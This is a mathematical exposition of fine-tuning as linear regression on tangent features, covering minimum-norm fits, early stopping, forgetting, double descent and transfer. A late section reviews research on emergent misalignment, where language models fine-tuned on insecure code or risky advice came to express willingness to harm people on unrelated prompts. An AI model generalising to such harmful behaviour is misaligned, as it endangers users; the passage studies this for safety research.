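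The distance between the two tasks therefore does not determine how well fine-tuning works. Shachaf and colleagues illustrate this with 1,000-dimensional inputs that vary strongly along 50 directions and weakly along the other 950. They compare two pairs of source and target tasks, with the same distance between the tasks in each pair. With very few training examples, the test error was higher for the pair that differed only in the strong directions than for the pair that differed only in the weak ones. But the error for the first pair fell to zero well before the number of examples reached 1,000. Training inputs cover the strong directions sooner, so the null space soon contains little of the difference between these tasks.

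Individual predictions in the three-weight example vary just as much:

| Features of new input | True correction | Correction after fine-tuning | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 2) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| (1, 1, −1) | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The feature vector (1, 1, 2) is the sum of the two training inputs' features, so fitting the training inputs also corrects the output there. The vector (1, 1, −1) is orthogonal to both, so fine-tuning leaves the pretrained output and its error unchanged. Most inputs, such as (1, 0, 0), lie between these cases, and fine-tuning removes part of their error.

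The second row is the worrying one. The pretrained network had this input right, the training labels contained no mistakes, and fine-tuning still made the output wrong by 1. To see how, look at what one gradient step does to the output at a new input x. It adds

η[e₁φ(x₁)·φ(x) + … + eₙφ(xₙ)·φ(x)],

where e₁, …, eₙ are the current training residuals. The features (0, 1, 0) have inner product 0 with the first training example and 1 with the second. The first step leaves this input alone, because the second residual is still zero. But that step also makes the second training output too high by 1. When later steps push it back down, they push the output at (0, 1, 0) down as well, by a total of 1.

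Fine-tuning cannot increase the total parameter error here, because projection never lengthens a vector, but it can increase the test error. If every test input had features (0, 1, 0), the test error would rise from 0 to 1. If the test inputs varied equally in all directions, Σ would be a multiple of the identity, and fine-tuning on exact labels could not increase the test error. Whether fine-tuning helps on a given kind of input depends on whether the input's features resemble those of the training set, and on whether the corrections learned from that set are right for that input.

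### Leave-one-out residuals

At the interpolant, every training residual is zero, so the residuals no longer help estimate the error on new inputs. We can instead leave out one example, fit the others, and check the prediction for the missing one. K⁻¹ gives the prediction errors for all n left-out examples at once, without n separate fits.

Let pᵢ be the correction predicted for example i by the fit to the others. Now replace rᵢ with pᵢ and fit all n examples. The leave-one-out displacement already fits all of these values, and it lies in the row space, so it is the minimum-norm solution to the altered problem as well. It uses no multiple of φ(xᵢ), so its i-th coefficient is zero. The altered residuals differ from r only in entry i, by rᵢ − pᵢ, which means that

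[K⁻¹r]ᵢ − [K⁻¹]ᵢᵢ(rᵢ − pᵢ) = 0.

The leave-one-out residual is therefore

rᵢ − pᵢ = [K⁻¹r]ᵢ / [K⁻¹]ᵢᵢ.

In the example, K⁻¹r = (2, −1) and both diagonal entries of K⁻¹ are ⅔, so the leave-one-out residuals are 3 and −1.5. Retraining without each example in turn gives the same numbers. Without the first example, the only remaining target residual is 0, so the displacement stays at zero and the prediction misses the first example by 3. Without the second, training ends at (1.5, 0, 1.5), which raises the second output by 1.5 when it should not have changed.

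The denominator, 1/[K⁻¹]ᵢᵢ, is the squared distance from φ(xᵢ) to the space spanned by the other examples' features. It is 1.5 for both examples here. Each coefficient in the minimum-norm solution is therefore a leave-one-out residual divided by this squared distance. In the near-contradiction, leaving out the second example gives a residual of only −2, but the squared distance from its features to the first example's direction is 0.01, so its coefficient is −200.

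### Stopping early or penalising displacement

Training doesn't have to run until the residual vanishes. One can stop after t steps, or add the ridge penalty ½s‖w‖² to the loss and train to convergence. The ridge solution, Φᵀ(K + sI)⁻¹r, leaves the training residual

e = s(K + sI)⁻¹r.

Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, the penalty leaves a fraction s/(s + λ) of the target residual unfitted. Early stopping after t steps leaves (1 − ηλ)ᵗ, which is close to exp(−ηtλ) for small steps. Both methods fit the patterns with large eigenvalues and leave those with small eigenvalues mostly unfitted. If s = 1/(ηt), the transition from fitted to unfitted patterns occurs at about the same eigenvalue for both methods.

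With s = 1, the penalty leaves a quarter of the (1, 1) pattern and half of the (1, −1) pattern unlearned in the example. Three steps with η = ⅓ correspond to the same s but leave none of the first pattern and about 30% of the second. In general, for small steps, exp(−λ/s) is always below s/(s + λ), so early stopping at the matched setting fits more of every pattern than the penalty does. The difference is largest for patterns whose eigenvalues are well above s, which early stopping fits almost completely.

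With exact labels and enough time, neither method improves the parameter error, because longer training only reduces it further. Both help when labels are noisy, because the slow patterns then amplify the noise (see the next section). They also keep the displacement small, which makes the linear approximation safer. Neither can recover the null-space component of the true parameters.

Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, compare the expected squared parameter errors of early stopping and the ridge penalty on noisy labels, using infinitely small gradient steps. For any feature matrix and stopping time, the error from early stopping is at most 1.69 times the error from the penalty at the matching strength. When both methods are tuned optimally and the errors are averaged over true weights that point in random directions, the ratio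 lies between 1 and 1.22. It can't be lower than 1 because no method has a lower average error than the optimally tuned penalty.

For some problems, early stopping can outperform the penalty by much more. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression*, prove that early stopping's test error is always within a constant factor of the penalty's, under fairly restrictive assumptions about the features. They also find problems where even the best penalty has a larger test error than early stopping, by a factor that grows as a power of the sample size. When the signal lies mainly along directions with large eigenvalues, a penalty strong enough to suppress noise in the directions with small eigenvalues also shrinks the signal. Early stopping shrinks the signal much less.

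*Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent* (2025) finds that a well-chosen penalty can come close to the best achievable error, while optimal early stopping can do so only in degenerate cases. This seems to conflict with the earlier result, but the two are compatible because the paper's benchmark is itself an optimal penalty and because a constant factor, such as 1.22, allows a gap that never closes.

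Combining early stopping with a penalty reduces the harm from a poorly chosen penalty strength. *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (2024) compares penalties of different strengths in simulations with 40 examples and 100 weights. When the penalty was too weak, stopping at the right time gave about the same error as training to convergence with the best penalty. When it was too strong, early stopping helped less, because it cannot undo the penalty's shrinkage.

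The best stopping time also depends on the amount of data. Chen and colleagues repeated their experiment with sampled words as labels instead of full output probabilities, which adds noise. With 500 training sequences, the error was lowest after 100 steps and then rose. Each time they doubled the data, the best stopping time moved later, to 190, 330, 560 and then 880 steps.

### Learning tasks in turn

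Developers often fine-tune a model on one task and later on another, without going back to the first task's data. If the features stay fixed, each new fit moves the displacement to the nearest point that solves the new task. Suppose one true displacement solves all the tasks. Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, show that each fit then projects the parameter error onto the null space of the current task. After k tasks,

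δ_k = P_k ⋯ P₂P₁w_true,

where P_m is the projection onto the null space of task m. The parameter error never gets longer, so in this sense the model always improves. But P₂ can turn the error out of the first task's null space, and the model then gets some of the first task's examples wrong again. This is forgetting, which Evron and colleagues measure as the average squared error on all the tasks seen so far.

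The three-weight example can be extended with a second task, the single input (0, 1, 0), whose output is now too low by 1. Fitting it adds (0, 1, 0) to the displacement, which moves from (2, −1, 1) to (2, 0, 1). The parameter error goes from (1, 1, −1) to (1, 0, −1), and its squared length falls from 3 to 2. But the output for the earlier example (0, 1, 1), which was correct, is now too high by 1.

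Two other choices of second task would have caused no forgetting. The model already predicts (1, 1, 2) correctly, so training on it changes nothing. Training on (1, 1, −1) would move the weights to their true values without changing either earlier output. Evron and colleagues prove that fitting a second task never causes forgetting, whatever the labels, exactly when every principal angle between the two tasks' row spaces is 0° or 90°. The angle is 0° for (1, 1, 2) and 90° for (1, 1, −1). The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a direction in one space and a direction in the other. Each later one is the smallest such angle among directions perpendicular to those already chosen. In the original example, the features (0, 1, 0) make an angle of about 35° with the first task's row space.

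Over a long sequence of tasks, forgetting can be almost total. Evron and colleagues scale the problem so that forgetting is at most 1, and construct sequences of k different tasks where it reaches 1 − O(1/√k). Consecutive tasks are so similar that each fit barely reduces the parameter error. But the last task is nearly perpendicular to most of the earlier ones, so the error that remains after fitting it lies almost entirely along the directions of their examples.

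### Why repetition helps

If the model in the example returns to the first task, the parameter error becomes ⅔·(1, 1, −1). Fitting (0, 1, 0) again reduces it to ⅔·(1, 0, −1), so the model's prediction on the earlier example (0, 1, 1) is off by ⅔ instead of 1. Each further round of both tasks multiplies the errors by ⅔. The two tasks together span all three directions, so alternating between them converges to the true parameters, which training on either task alone could not do.

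For two alternating tasks, Evron and colleagues show that forgetting after k fits is at most

½cᵏ⁻¹(1 − c),

where c is the squared cosine of a non-zero principal angle, and one takes the largest value over all of these angles. If the tasks are nearly identical, c is close to 1 and the parameter error shrinks very slowly. But 1 − c is then small, because an error that solves one task almost solves the other. If c is small, the factor cᵏ⁻¹ removes the error quickly. The worst case lies in between, and for large k it is about 1/(2ek), where e ≈ 2.718. Forgetting therefore fades at a guaranteed rate even when convergence to the truth is arbitrarily slow.

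The formula also shows how forgetting depends on the angle between tasks, which is smaller when the tasks are more similar. After a single pass, forgetting is greatest at 45°, where it can reach 1/8. After ten fits, it is greatest at about 18°, where it can reach about 0.02. Similar tasks therefore cause little forgetting at first, but the most after many fits.

With three or more tasks, the projections combine in a less simple way. For T tasks in a fixed cycle, Evron and colleagues prove that worst-case forgetting is at most T²/√k and at least of order T²/k. When tasks are drawn at random from the collection, they prove a bound of order d/k, where d is the number of weights. That bound is too loose to be useful for a network with billions of weights, so it left open whether large models forget more in the worst case.

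### The rate under random order

Tasks do not need to repeat if the sequence is long and its order is random. Evron, Levinstein and colleagues (2025), in *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back*, noticed that fitting a whole task to convergence has the same effect as one step of stochastic gradient descent on a modified loss. This loss is half the squared distance from the current weights to the task's nearest solution, and a step of size 1 covers exactly that distance. They then used known techniques for stochastic gradient descent to prove a bound of order 1/k^(1/4) that does not depend on the number of weights. They also proved a similar rate for a random order in which each task appears only once.

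Levinstein, Attia and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Rates in Continual Linear Regression via Increasing Regularization*, improved the rate by either penalising the squared distance from the previous task's solution or limiting the number of gradient steps on each task. With a suitable fixed regularisation strength, the expected average error over all tasks falls as (log k)/k. If the penalty grows from task to task, the rate is 1/k. They showed that no method can beat 1/k in the worst case, because some tasks may not have appeared yet.

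Whether plain sequential fitting needs this help is an old question. In 1937, the year before Cimmino's method, Stefan Kaczmarz proposed solving a system of linear equations by moving to the nearest solution of one equation at a time, which is the same as fine-tuning on tasks of one example each. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Randomized Kaczmarz and SGD with Greedy Step Size* (2026) proved a rate of 1/k^(3/4) after k steps for the random-order version. Two months later, *How AI settled the complexity of the oldest SGD algorithm* (Dereziński and Dong, 2026) reported a proof of the optimal rate, 1/k.

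Two AI models found the proof. Gemini Deep Think reduced the problem to an inequality about repeated random projections, but justified it with a theorem that isn't in the paper it cited. Dereziński and Dong then gave the inequality to ChatGPT Pro, which proved it. The inequality is easy to prove for a single number y between 0 and 1. The terms (1 − y), (1 − y)y, (1 − y)y², … never increase and add up to at most 1, so the term with yᵏ is at most 1/(k + 1). The two-task formula has the same trade-off. Random projections are harder because their order matters, so the proof averages over versions of the sequence with one projection left out.

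Schliserman and Koren (2026), in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime*, extended the rate to larger step sizes and applied it to forgetting. Plain fine-tuning in random order therefore achieves the best possible rate, and the penalties of Levinstein and colleagues can improve it only by a constant factor. That improvement could still be useful over a handful of tasks, where a rate in k guarantees little.

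All these bounds assume that some displacement solves every task. If tasks contradict each other, the model has to forget one to learn the other. The bounds also assume fixed features, but there is evidence that features change when real networks forget. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) trained image networks on separate tasks made from CIFAR-10 classes, then fitted a new linear model to the activations of the networks that had forgotten. For two of the architectures, this model was only about one percentage point less accurate than the original network before forgetting. Most of the information about the old task was therefore still present, as it would be with fixed features. But the new linear model relied more on activations from earlier layers than a linear model fitted before forgetting, which suggests that training on the second task had changed the later layers.

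## When does the minimum-norm fit generalise well?

With exact labels, fitting the training data could only bring the weights closer to the truth. Real labels contain mistakes, and an interpolant fits those too. Suppose each target residual is the output of the true displacement plus an independent error,

r = Φw_true + ε,

where the entries of ε average to zero and have variance σ². When K is invertible, the minimum-norm interpolant becomes

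w* = P_row w_true + ΦᵀK⁻¹ε.

The second term is the displacement that fits the noise. Now square the error on a new input and average over the noise. The cross terms vanish, and two parts remain, as in a standard lemma that Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, restate:

expected test error = w_trueᵀP_null Σ P_null w_true + σ² · trace(K⁻¹ΦΣΦᵀK⁻¹).

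The first part is the error from what the fit does not learn from the data, which the previous section derived. The second is the error from label noise. Both measure error against the true output, not against new noisy labels.

If the features vary equally in all directions, so that Σ = I, the noise part is

σ²(1/λ₁ + … + 1/λₙ),

where the λs are the eigenvalues of K. In the three-weight example they are 3 and 1, so the noise part is (⅓ + 1)σ² = 4σ²/3. With the true displacement (3, 0, 0), the unlearned part is 3.

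Small eigenvalues dominate this sum. Noise is on average equally large along every eigenvector of K, but fitting a pattern with a smaller eigenvalue takes a longer displacement, which also affects predictions on new inputs. In the near-contradiction, the eigenvalues are about 4.005 and 0.005 and the noise part is about 200σ², so label errors of typical size 0.1 would add 2 to the test error. In the original example, they would add only 0.013.

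Noise is also a reason to stop training early. The test error in the original example is 9 before fine-tuning, so interpolating reduces it only if σ² is below 4.5. After one step with η = ⅓, the test error is 5 from what is still unlearned plus 4σ²/9 from noise. If σ² exceeds 2.25, stopping after that step gives a lower test error than training to convergence.

### The peak near equal numbers of weights and examples

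These figures depend on the particular training examples. Hastie and colleagues work out what happens for large random training sets. In their simplest case, the entries of each feature vector are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and p and n grow in a fixed ratio. If there are more weights than examples, the two parts approach

‖w_true‖²(1 − n/p) and σ²n/(p − n).

If there are fewer weights than examples, nothing stays unlearned and the noise part approaches σ²p/(n − p). For ‖w_true‖² = 5 and σ² = 1, the formulas give:

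| Weights per example (p/n) | Unlearned part | Noise part | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 1.1 | 0.45 | 10 | 10.45 |
| 1.8 | 2.22 | 1.25 | 3.47 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 0.11 | 4.61 |

The error grows without bound as p/n approaches 1. With about as many weights as examples, the examples' feature vectors have almost no component along some direction in weight space. The labels still determine how far the weights move along that direction, so a little noise in the labels can move them a long way. Adding more weights makes the feature vectors more nearly orthogonal, which raises the smallest eigenvalues of K, so the error falls again. This pattern is known as double descent.

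The peak matters most when someone tunes only an output layer. With 1,000 weights and the values above, going from 500 examples to 950 would raise the test error from 3.5 to about 19. A ridge penalty prevents this. Misiakiewicz and Montanari attribute the peak to too little regularisation and find that it disappears with the best penalty at each size.

Without fine-tuning, the error is 5. Beyond the peak in the table, when there are many weights per example, the fit is barely better, because it learns only a fraction n/p of the truth. With 24 examples and 10⁸ weights, that fraction is about a quarter of a millionth. If pretrained features varied equally in all directions, fine-tuning on so few examples would barely reduce the error.

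### How a fit can absorb noise harmlessly

Suppose instead that the features vary strongly in a few directions and weakly in very many. Take 10 directions with variance 1, another 100,000 with variance 0.0001, and 1,000 training examples. The weak features of a single example have a combined squared length of about 10. The weak features of two different examples are almost orthogonal, with an inner product of around 0.03. So the weak directions add about 10 to each diagonal entry of K and hardly anything elsewhere:

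K ≈ K_strong + 10I.

This is the matrix that ridge regression with penalty strength 10 would use on the strong features alone. The fit still matches every label exactly, but it uses each example's own weak features to match most of the noise in that example's label. A new input has different weak features, so this noise barely affects its prediction.

Misiakiewicz and Montanari call this effect self-induced regularisation. To calculate it in general, write μ₁ ≥ μ₂ ≥ … for the eigenvalues of Σ and find the number κ for which

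μ₁/(μ₁ + κ) + … + μ_p/(μ_p + κ) = n.

Each term is close to 1 if μᵢ is much larger than κ and close to 0 if it is much smaller. Let wᵢ be the component of w_true along direction i, and let D be the sum of the squares of the same terms. Under conditions on the features, the two parts of the test error are then close to

[μ₁w₁²κ²/(μ₁ + κ)² + … + μ_p w_p²κ²/(μ_p + κ)²] / (1 − D/n) and σ²D/(n − D).

In the example, κ = 0.01 and D ≈ 19.6, so the noise part is only 0.02σ². Fine-tuning leaves about a ten-thousandth of the error from the strong directions and almost all of the error from the weak ones. The fit generalises well only if nearly everything it has to learn lies in the strong directions.

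Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when this happens. They use two measures of how many directions remain after the strongest k:

r_k = (μ_{k+1} + μ_{k+2} + …)/μ_{k+1}

R_k = (μ_{k+1} + μ_{k+2} + …)²/(μ²_{k+1} + μ²_{k+2} + …).

If all the remaining directions have the same variance, both effective ranks equal the number of directions. If a few of them dominate, both are smaller. Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least a constant multiple of n. These are the directions too strong to serve as a hiding place for noise. Bartlett and colleagues prove that, unless k* is itself a sizeable fraction of n, the noise part is within constant factors of

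σ²(k*/n + n/R_{k*}).

Here k* = 10 and R_{k*} = 100,000, so the bracket is 0.01 + 0.01, which agrees with the calculation above. Their bound on the error in learning the true weights also depends on r₀/n, which is 0.02 here. They call the features benign if r₀/n, k*/n and n/R_{k*} all tend to zero as n grows.

These conditions are in tension because the weak directions must be numerous enough to dilute the noise, yet their total variance must be small compared with n. For a fixed infinite list of eigenvalues, very few decay rates satisfy both. If μ_k falls like 1/k², for example, r_k grows only in proportion to k, so k* stays a fixed fraction of n and the error from noise does not vanish as n grows. Among eigenvalues of the form k^(−α)(ln(k + 1))^(−β), only those with α = 1 and β > 1 are benign.

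Overfitting can be benign under broader conditions when the dimension is finite but grows with the sample size n. Suppose the original eigenvalues fall exponentially and every direction also gets the same small amount of extra variance. Bartlett and colleagues show that overfitting is then benign if the dimension grows faster than n and the total extra variance grows more slowly than n but is not exponentially small relative to n.

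The theorem assumes that the features are a rotation and rescaling of independent variables with light tails. Tangent features may not satisfy this assumption, and it can matter. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) finds that Gaussian and non-Gaussian features can give very different results when the fit minimises a norm other than the Euclidean one.

### Which task differences are cheap to learn

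In fine-tuning, the displacement has to supply the difference between the source task and the target task, so the question is where that difference lies. Shachaf and colleagues answer it in their Theorem 4.2, which bounds the test error without reference to the particular training set. Write Δ = θ_T − θ_S for the difference between the true weights, and split it into Δ_top, its part along the m strongest directions, and Δ_rest. With high probability,

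test error ≤ 2g³‖Δ_top‖²/μ_m² + 2g‖Δ_rest‖².

The quantity g bounds the error in estimating the covariance matrix Σ from the training inputs. It depends on the total variance and shrinks like 1/√n once there are enough examples. The term for the strong directions contains g³, so it then falls like n^(−1.5), while the term for the weak directions falls only like n^(−0.5). Differences along the strong directions therefore matter more when there are few examples and g is large, and those along the weak directions matter more when there are many examples.

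The simulation described in the previous section, where 50 eigenvalues equal 1.5 and the other 950 equal 0.3, showed this change of order. The formula with κ shows roughly where it happens. For exact labels and a task difference of length 1, it gives:

| Training examples | Error if the tasks differ in the 50 strong directions | Error if they differ in the 950 weak directions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 0.30 |
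| 100 | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| 500 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 900 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

The two errors are equal at about 330 examples.

Theorem 4.2 contains an unspecified constant, so it can rank tasks but cannot predict an error rate. Shachaf and colleagues therefore checked the ranking on pairs of MNIST tasks, such as learning to tell 2 from 3 and then 5 from 6. With 15 training examples, their bound with m = 2 accounted for 89% of the variation in performance between task pairs (R² = 0.89). A version of Bartlett and colleagues' bound accounted for 75%, and the plain distance ‖Δ‖² for 68%. On these digits, distance alone is a fair guide to performance, but also knowing which directions the difference lies in gives a better one.

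### What pretraining does to the features

For a real network, nobody knows w_true or Σ. The training data can still reveal the test error through the leave-one-out residuals, [K⁻¹r]ᵢ/[K⁻¹]ᵢᵢ. Generalised cross-validation, a method from the 1970s, replaces the separate denominators with their average. Without a ridge penalty, its estimate is

(average of the squared entries of K⁻¹r) / (average diagonal entry of K⁻¹)².

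In the three-weight example this is 2.5/(⅔)² = 5.625, the same as the average squared leave-one-out residual, because the two diagonal entries are equal.

Wei and colleagues tested the ridge regression version of the estimate on the tangent features of image networks. They varied the number of examples and the penalty, and more than 90% of the predictions were within 0.09 of the true test error, in both absolute and relative terms. For four pretrained networks, the correlation between prediction and outcome was between 0.98 and 1.00. An estimate that used only the eigenvalues had lower correlations, from 0.67 to 0.98.

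They also tried to predict test error from ‖w‖/√n, where ‖w‖ is the length of the fitted displacement and n is the amount of data. This ratio appears in many classical bounds, but its correlation with test error was negative, between −0.48 and −0.79. With more data, the fitted displacement grew faster than √n while the test error fell. So although gradient descent finds the shortest displacement that fits the data, a short displacement does not indicate a low test error. Wei and colleagues conclude that the true displacement is long enough to treat as infinite.

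Wei and colleagues found that pretrained features, which generalise better than random ones, were also spread over more directions. On CIFAR-100, the i-th eigenvalue of Σ fell roughly like i^(−1.26) for a pretrained network and i^(−1.48) for a random one. The better generalisation therefore can't be explained by pretraining compressing the data into fewer dimensions, with a few dominant eigenvalues.

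Pretraining helped because it moved more of the task onto directions with large eigenvalues. Direction i contributes μᵢwᵢ² to the variance of the correct outputs. They estimated that this contribution fell like i^(−1.02) for the random network and i^(−1.13) for the pretrained one. The small difference matters because a sum of terms that fall like i^(−1.02) converges extremely slowly, so for the random network most of the task lay in directions that no realistic dataset would cover.

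With the best penalty, ten times as much data reduced the squared error by about 3% for the random network and 25% for the pretrained one. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, the reductions were about 32% and 35%, so pretraining on photographs hardly changed how quickly the error fell with more data.

### When the old task gets in the way

Good features don't guarantee a good starting point. Tahir, Ganguli and Rotskoff (2025), in *Features are fate*, compare fine-tuning with training from scratch on the same target data. Their networks have several layers but no non-linearity, and the true weights of the source and target tasks are vectors of length 1 separated by an angle θ. The inputs vary equally in all d directions. With n < d examples, they find that

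fine-tuning error − error from scratch = (1 − n/d)(1 − 2cos θ).

The minimum-norm result explains the formula. Training from scratch has to learn the whole target vector, which has squared length 1, while fine-tuning has to learn only the difference between the tasks, which has squared length 2 − 2cos θ. In both cases, a fraction 1 − n/d of the squared length stays unlearned, and the noise term is the same. Fine-tuning therefore generalises better when cos θ > ½, or when θ is below 60°.

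Tuning only the last layer leads to a different result. Tahir and colleagues pretrain from very small initial weights, which leaves last-layer features that can represent only multiples of the source task. The error is then

sin²θ + (σ² + sin²θ)/(n − 2).

The first term is the part of the target that these features cannot express, and no amount of data removes it. For 500 dimensions, 250 examples and noise variance 0.04, the errors are:

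| Angle between tasks | No fine-tuning | Last layer only | All layers | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.54 |
| 60° | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 90° | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.54 |

At 90°, pretraining nearly doubles the error relative to training from scratch, because half of the irrelevant source task lies in the null space, where fine-tuning cannot remove it. A ridge penalty does not fix last-layer tuning in this model, because with plenty of data it only shrinks the weight on the one useful feature.

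Tahir and colleagues found a similar boundary between helpful and harmful pretraining when they tuned the last layer of ReLU networks with one hidden layer. They also proved that standard measures of distance between datasets can fail to predict whether transfer succeeds, because those measures ignore the features the network has learned.

### Does a preference for small changes make fine-tuning generalise broadly?

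A fit can also generalise in unwanted ways. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) recounts that after Betley and colleagues fine-tuned the language model GPT-4o on insecure code in 2025, it expressed a willingness to harm people in answers unrelated to code. This is called emergent misalignment. The minimum-norm result suggests that it may happen because making a model harmful everywhere takes a smaller change to the weights than making it harmful in one domain.

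In a toy model, all prompts share one feature, and coding prompts have a second feature of their own. The only training example is a coding prompt with features (3, 1) and target residual 10. Gradient descent from zero reaches the displacement (3, 1), which has squared length 10. On a non-coding prompt with features (3, 0), this raises the output by 9, nine tenths of the change on the training prompt. A displacement that fitted the example but affected only coding prompts would be (0, 10), with squared length 100.

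If we swap the sizes, the coding prompt has features (1, 3) and the other prompt has (1, 0). Gradient descent still finds the shortest displacement, (1, 3), but the output on the other prompt rises by only 1, because the inner product between the two prompts' features has changed. The explanation therefore works only if harmful training data and unrelated prompts have strongly overlapping features.

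Soligo and colleagues (2026) compared a general misaligned solution with a narrow one in language models. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports their finding that the general solution was much easier to reach, by measures of efficiency and stability. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) adds that the general solution had a lower loss and more influence on the pretraining distribution.

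We would expect this if the minimum-norm account were right, but the lower loss could also explain it more simply. The theorem ranks only displacements that fit the labels equally well. If the general solution fits better, gradient descent could end there even without a bias towards short displacements.

Even a comparison at equal loss would not show that a bias towards small norm determines which solution training reaches. The minimum-norm proof assumes a fixed row space, but in a real network the gradients change as the weights move, so training can end at an interpolant that is not the nearest one. Even if the general solution had a smaller norm than the narrow one, some other mechanism could have led training to either of them.

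Curvature is one such mechanism. In the theoretical analysis in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026), the first updates avoid the directions that matter for safety, but the curvature of the fine-tuning loss then bends the path towards them, and the damage grows with the fourth power of training time. A linear model's path doesn't bend in this way because its features never change.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice, varying the learning-rate schedule to look for a narrower solution. No schedule gave clearly better behaviour on other questions at the same or lower training loss. This is consistent with the linear model, where all convergent schedules lead to the same displacement. But Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the runs could equally have reached different solutions that were all broadly misaligned.

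The evidence is better for the part of the account that concerns overlapping features. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's internal activations on 822 prompts before fine-tuning and measured how far each prompt lay from the average training prompt. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. Over 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the original models. They averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer with the strongest correlation, and both choices make the relationship look stronger.

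Li and colleagues also roughly halved the rate of misaligned answers by rewriting training data from advice into code, or the reverse, without changing the content. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), misaligned models at first seemed to recover after only a few good examples, but much of this recovery came from differences in response length. This sensitivity to format and length is easier to reconcile with the linear model, where any change to the training inputs changes their features, than with the idea that one general solution is always the easiest to reach.

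Distance between activations is only a stand-in for the tangent kernel. Reddy and colleagues came closer to measuring the kernel by comparing gradients. They computed gradients for 6,000 examples of insecure code and 6,000 matching examples of secure code, then measured how similar each was to the gradients of harmful answers on other subjects. A randomly chosen insecure example scored higher than a randomly chosen secure one 60% of the time in a Qwen model and 87% of the time in a Mistral model (chance is 50%). However, these gradients were compressed, covered only the last four blocks of layers, and came from models that had already become misaligned, whereas the linear model requires gradients from before fine-tuning.

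The timing of the effect is harder to reconcile with a minimum-norm account. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and found consistent emergent misalignment in only two, both with more than 200 billion weights. In the runs that became misaligned, the models had learned an average of 93% of the coding task by the last checkpoint before the broader harm became detectable. By contrast, in the toy model, the output on the unrelated prompt rises in step with the output on the coding prompt from the start.

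With many training examples, the linear model can produce a delay if the broad change comes from patterns with small eigenvalues. But those patterns take the longest displacements to fit, so the broad change would no longer be the one that needs only a short displacement. Part of the delay may also come from how it was measured. Schreiber and Goldstein counted a checkpoint as safe if it did not differ significantly from a model trained on secure code, which could hide a small early change. Zhang and colleagues found that in most cases misalignment grew gradually as the training loss fell.

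## How do the optimiser, the loss and LoRA change the solution?

The minimum-norm proof requires every update to lie in the row space and training to reach an interpolant. Even if the features stay fixed, most optimisers other than gradient descent make updates outside the row space, and training with cross-entropy on class labels never reaches an interpolant. LoRA, which trains far fewer parameters, satisfies both conditions, but it has different features and so a different row space.

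### Different step sizes for different weights

Suppose each weight has its own step size. If S is the diagonal matrix of these multipliers, the update is

w_{t+1} = w_t + ηSΦᵀe_t.

Starting from zero, the displacement is now always S times a vector in the row space. The only interpolant of this form is

w_S = SΦᵀ(ΦSΦᵀ)⁻¹r.

Misiakiewicz and Montanari note that if each weight's gradient step is scaled by a fixed positive multiplier sᵢ, gradient descent from zero converges to the interpolant with the smallest value of w₁²/s₁ + … + w_p²/s_p. Training therefore relies more on the weights with large multipliers.

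The running example has features (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) and target residuals (3, 0), so its interpolants are (2 + c, −1 + c, 1 − c). If the step-size multiplier is 1 for the first two weights and s for the third, training ends at the interpolant with c = (1 − s)/(1 + 2s). Equal step sizes give (2, −1, 1), as before. Freezing the third weight (s = 0) gives (3, 0, 0), and as s grows the solution tends to (1.5, −1.5, 1.5). The correction on a new input with features (0, 0, 1) therefore rises from 0 towards 1.5 as s increases. Nonnenmacher and colleagues point out that a suitable matrix S can make training end at any interpolant.

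### Adam and sign descent

Adam, a standard optimiser for language models, sets these multipliers automatically. It keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. Early in a run with a small learning rate, the gradients have hardly changed, so the ratio is close to +1 or −1. Adam then behaves like sign descent, which moves every weight by the same amount η in whichever direction lowers the loss.

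Malladi and colleagues derive a kernel for sign descent by training on one example at a time. On example j, sign descent replaces the usual step, ηe_jφ(x_j), with η·sign(e_j)·sign(φ(x_j)), taking the sign of every entry. The output on another input x therefore changes by

η·sign(e_j)·[φ(x)·sign(φ(x_j))].

The bracketed term is the new kernel. The size of the residual no longer matters, so an example that is almost fitted causes as large a step as one that is far off. With a fixed step size, the outputs generally end up oscillating around the labels.

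This kernel is not symmetric. If two inputs have features (3, 4) and (1, 0), training on the second changes the first input's output in proportion to 3, while training on the first changes the second input's output in proportion to 1. Regression with an asymmetric kernel is awkward, so Malladi and colleagues also use the symmetric kernel sign(φ(x))·sign(φ(x′)), although it does not follow from the derivation.

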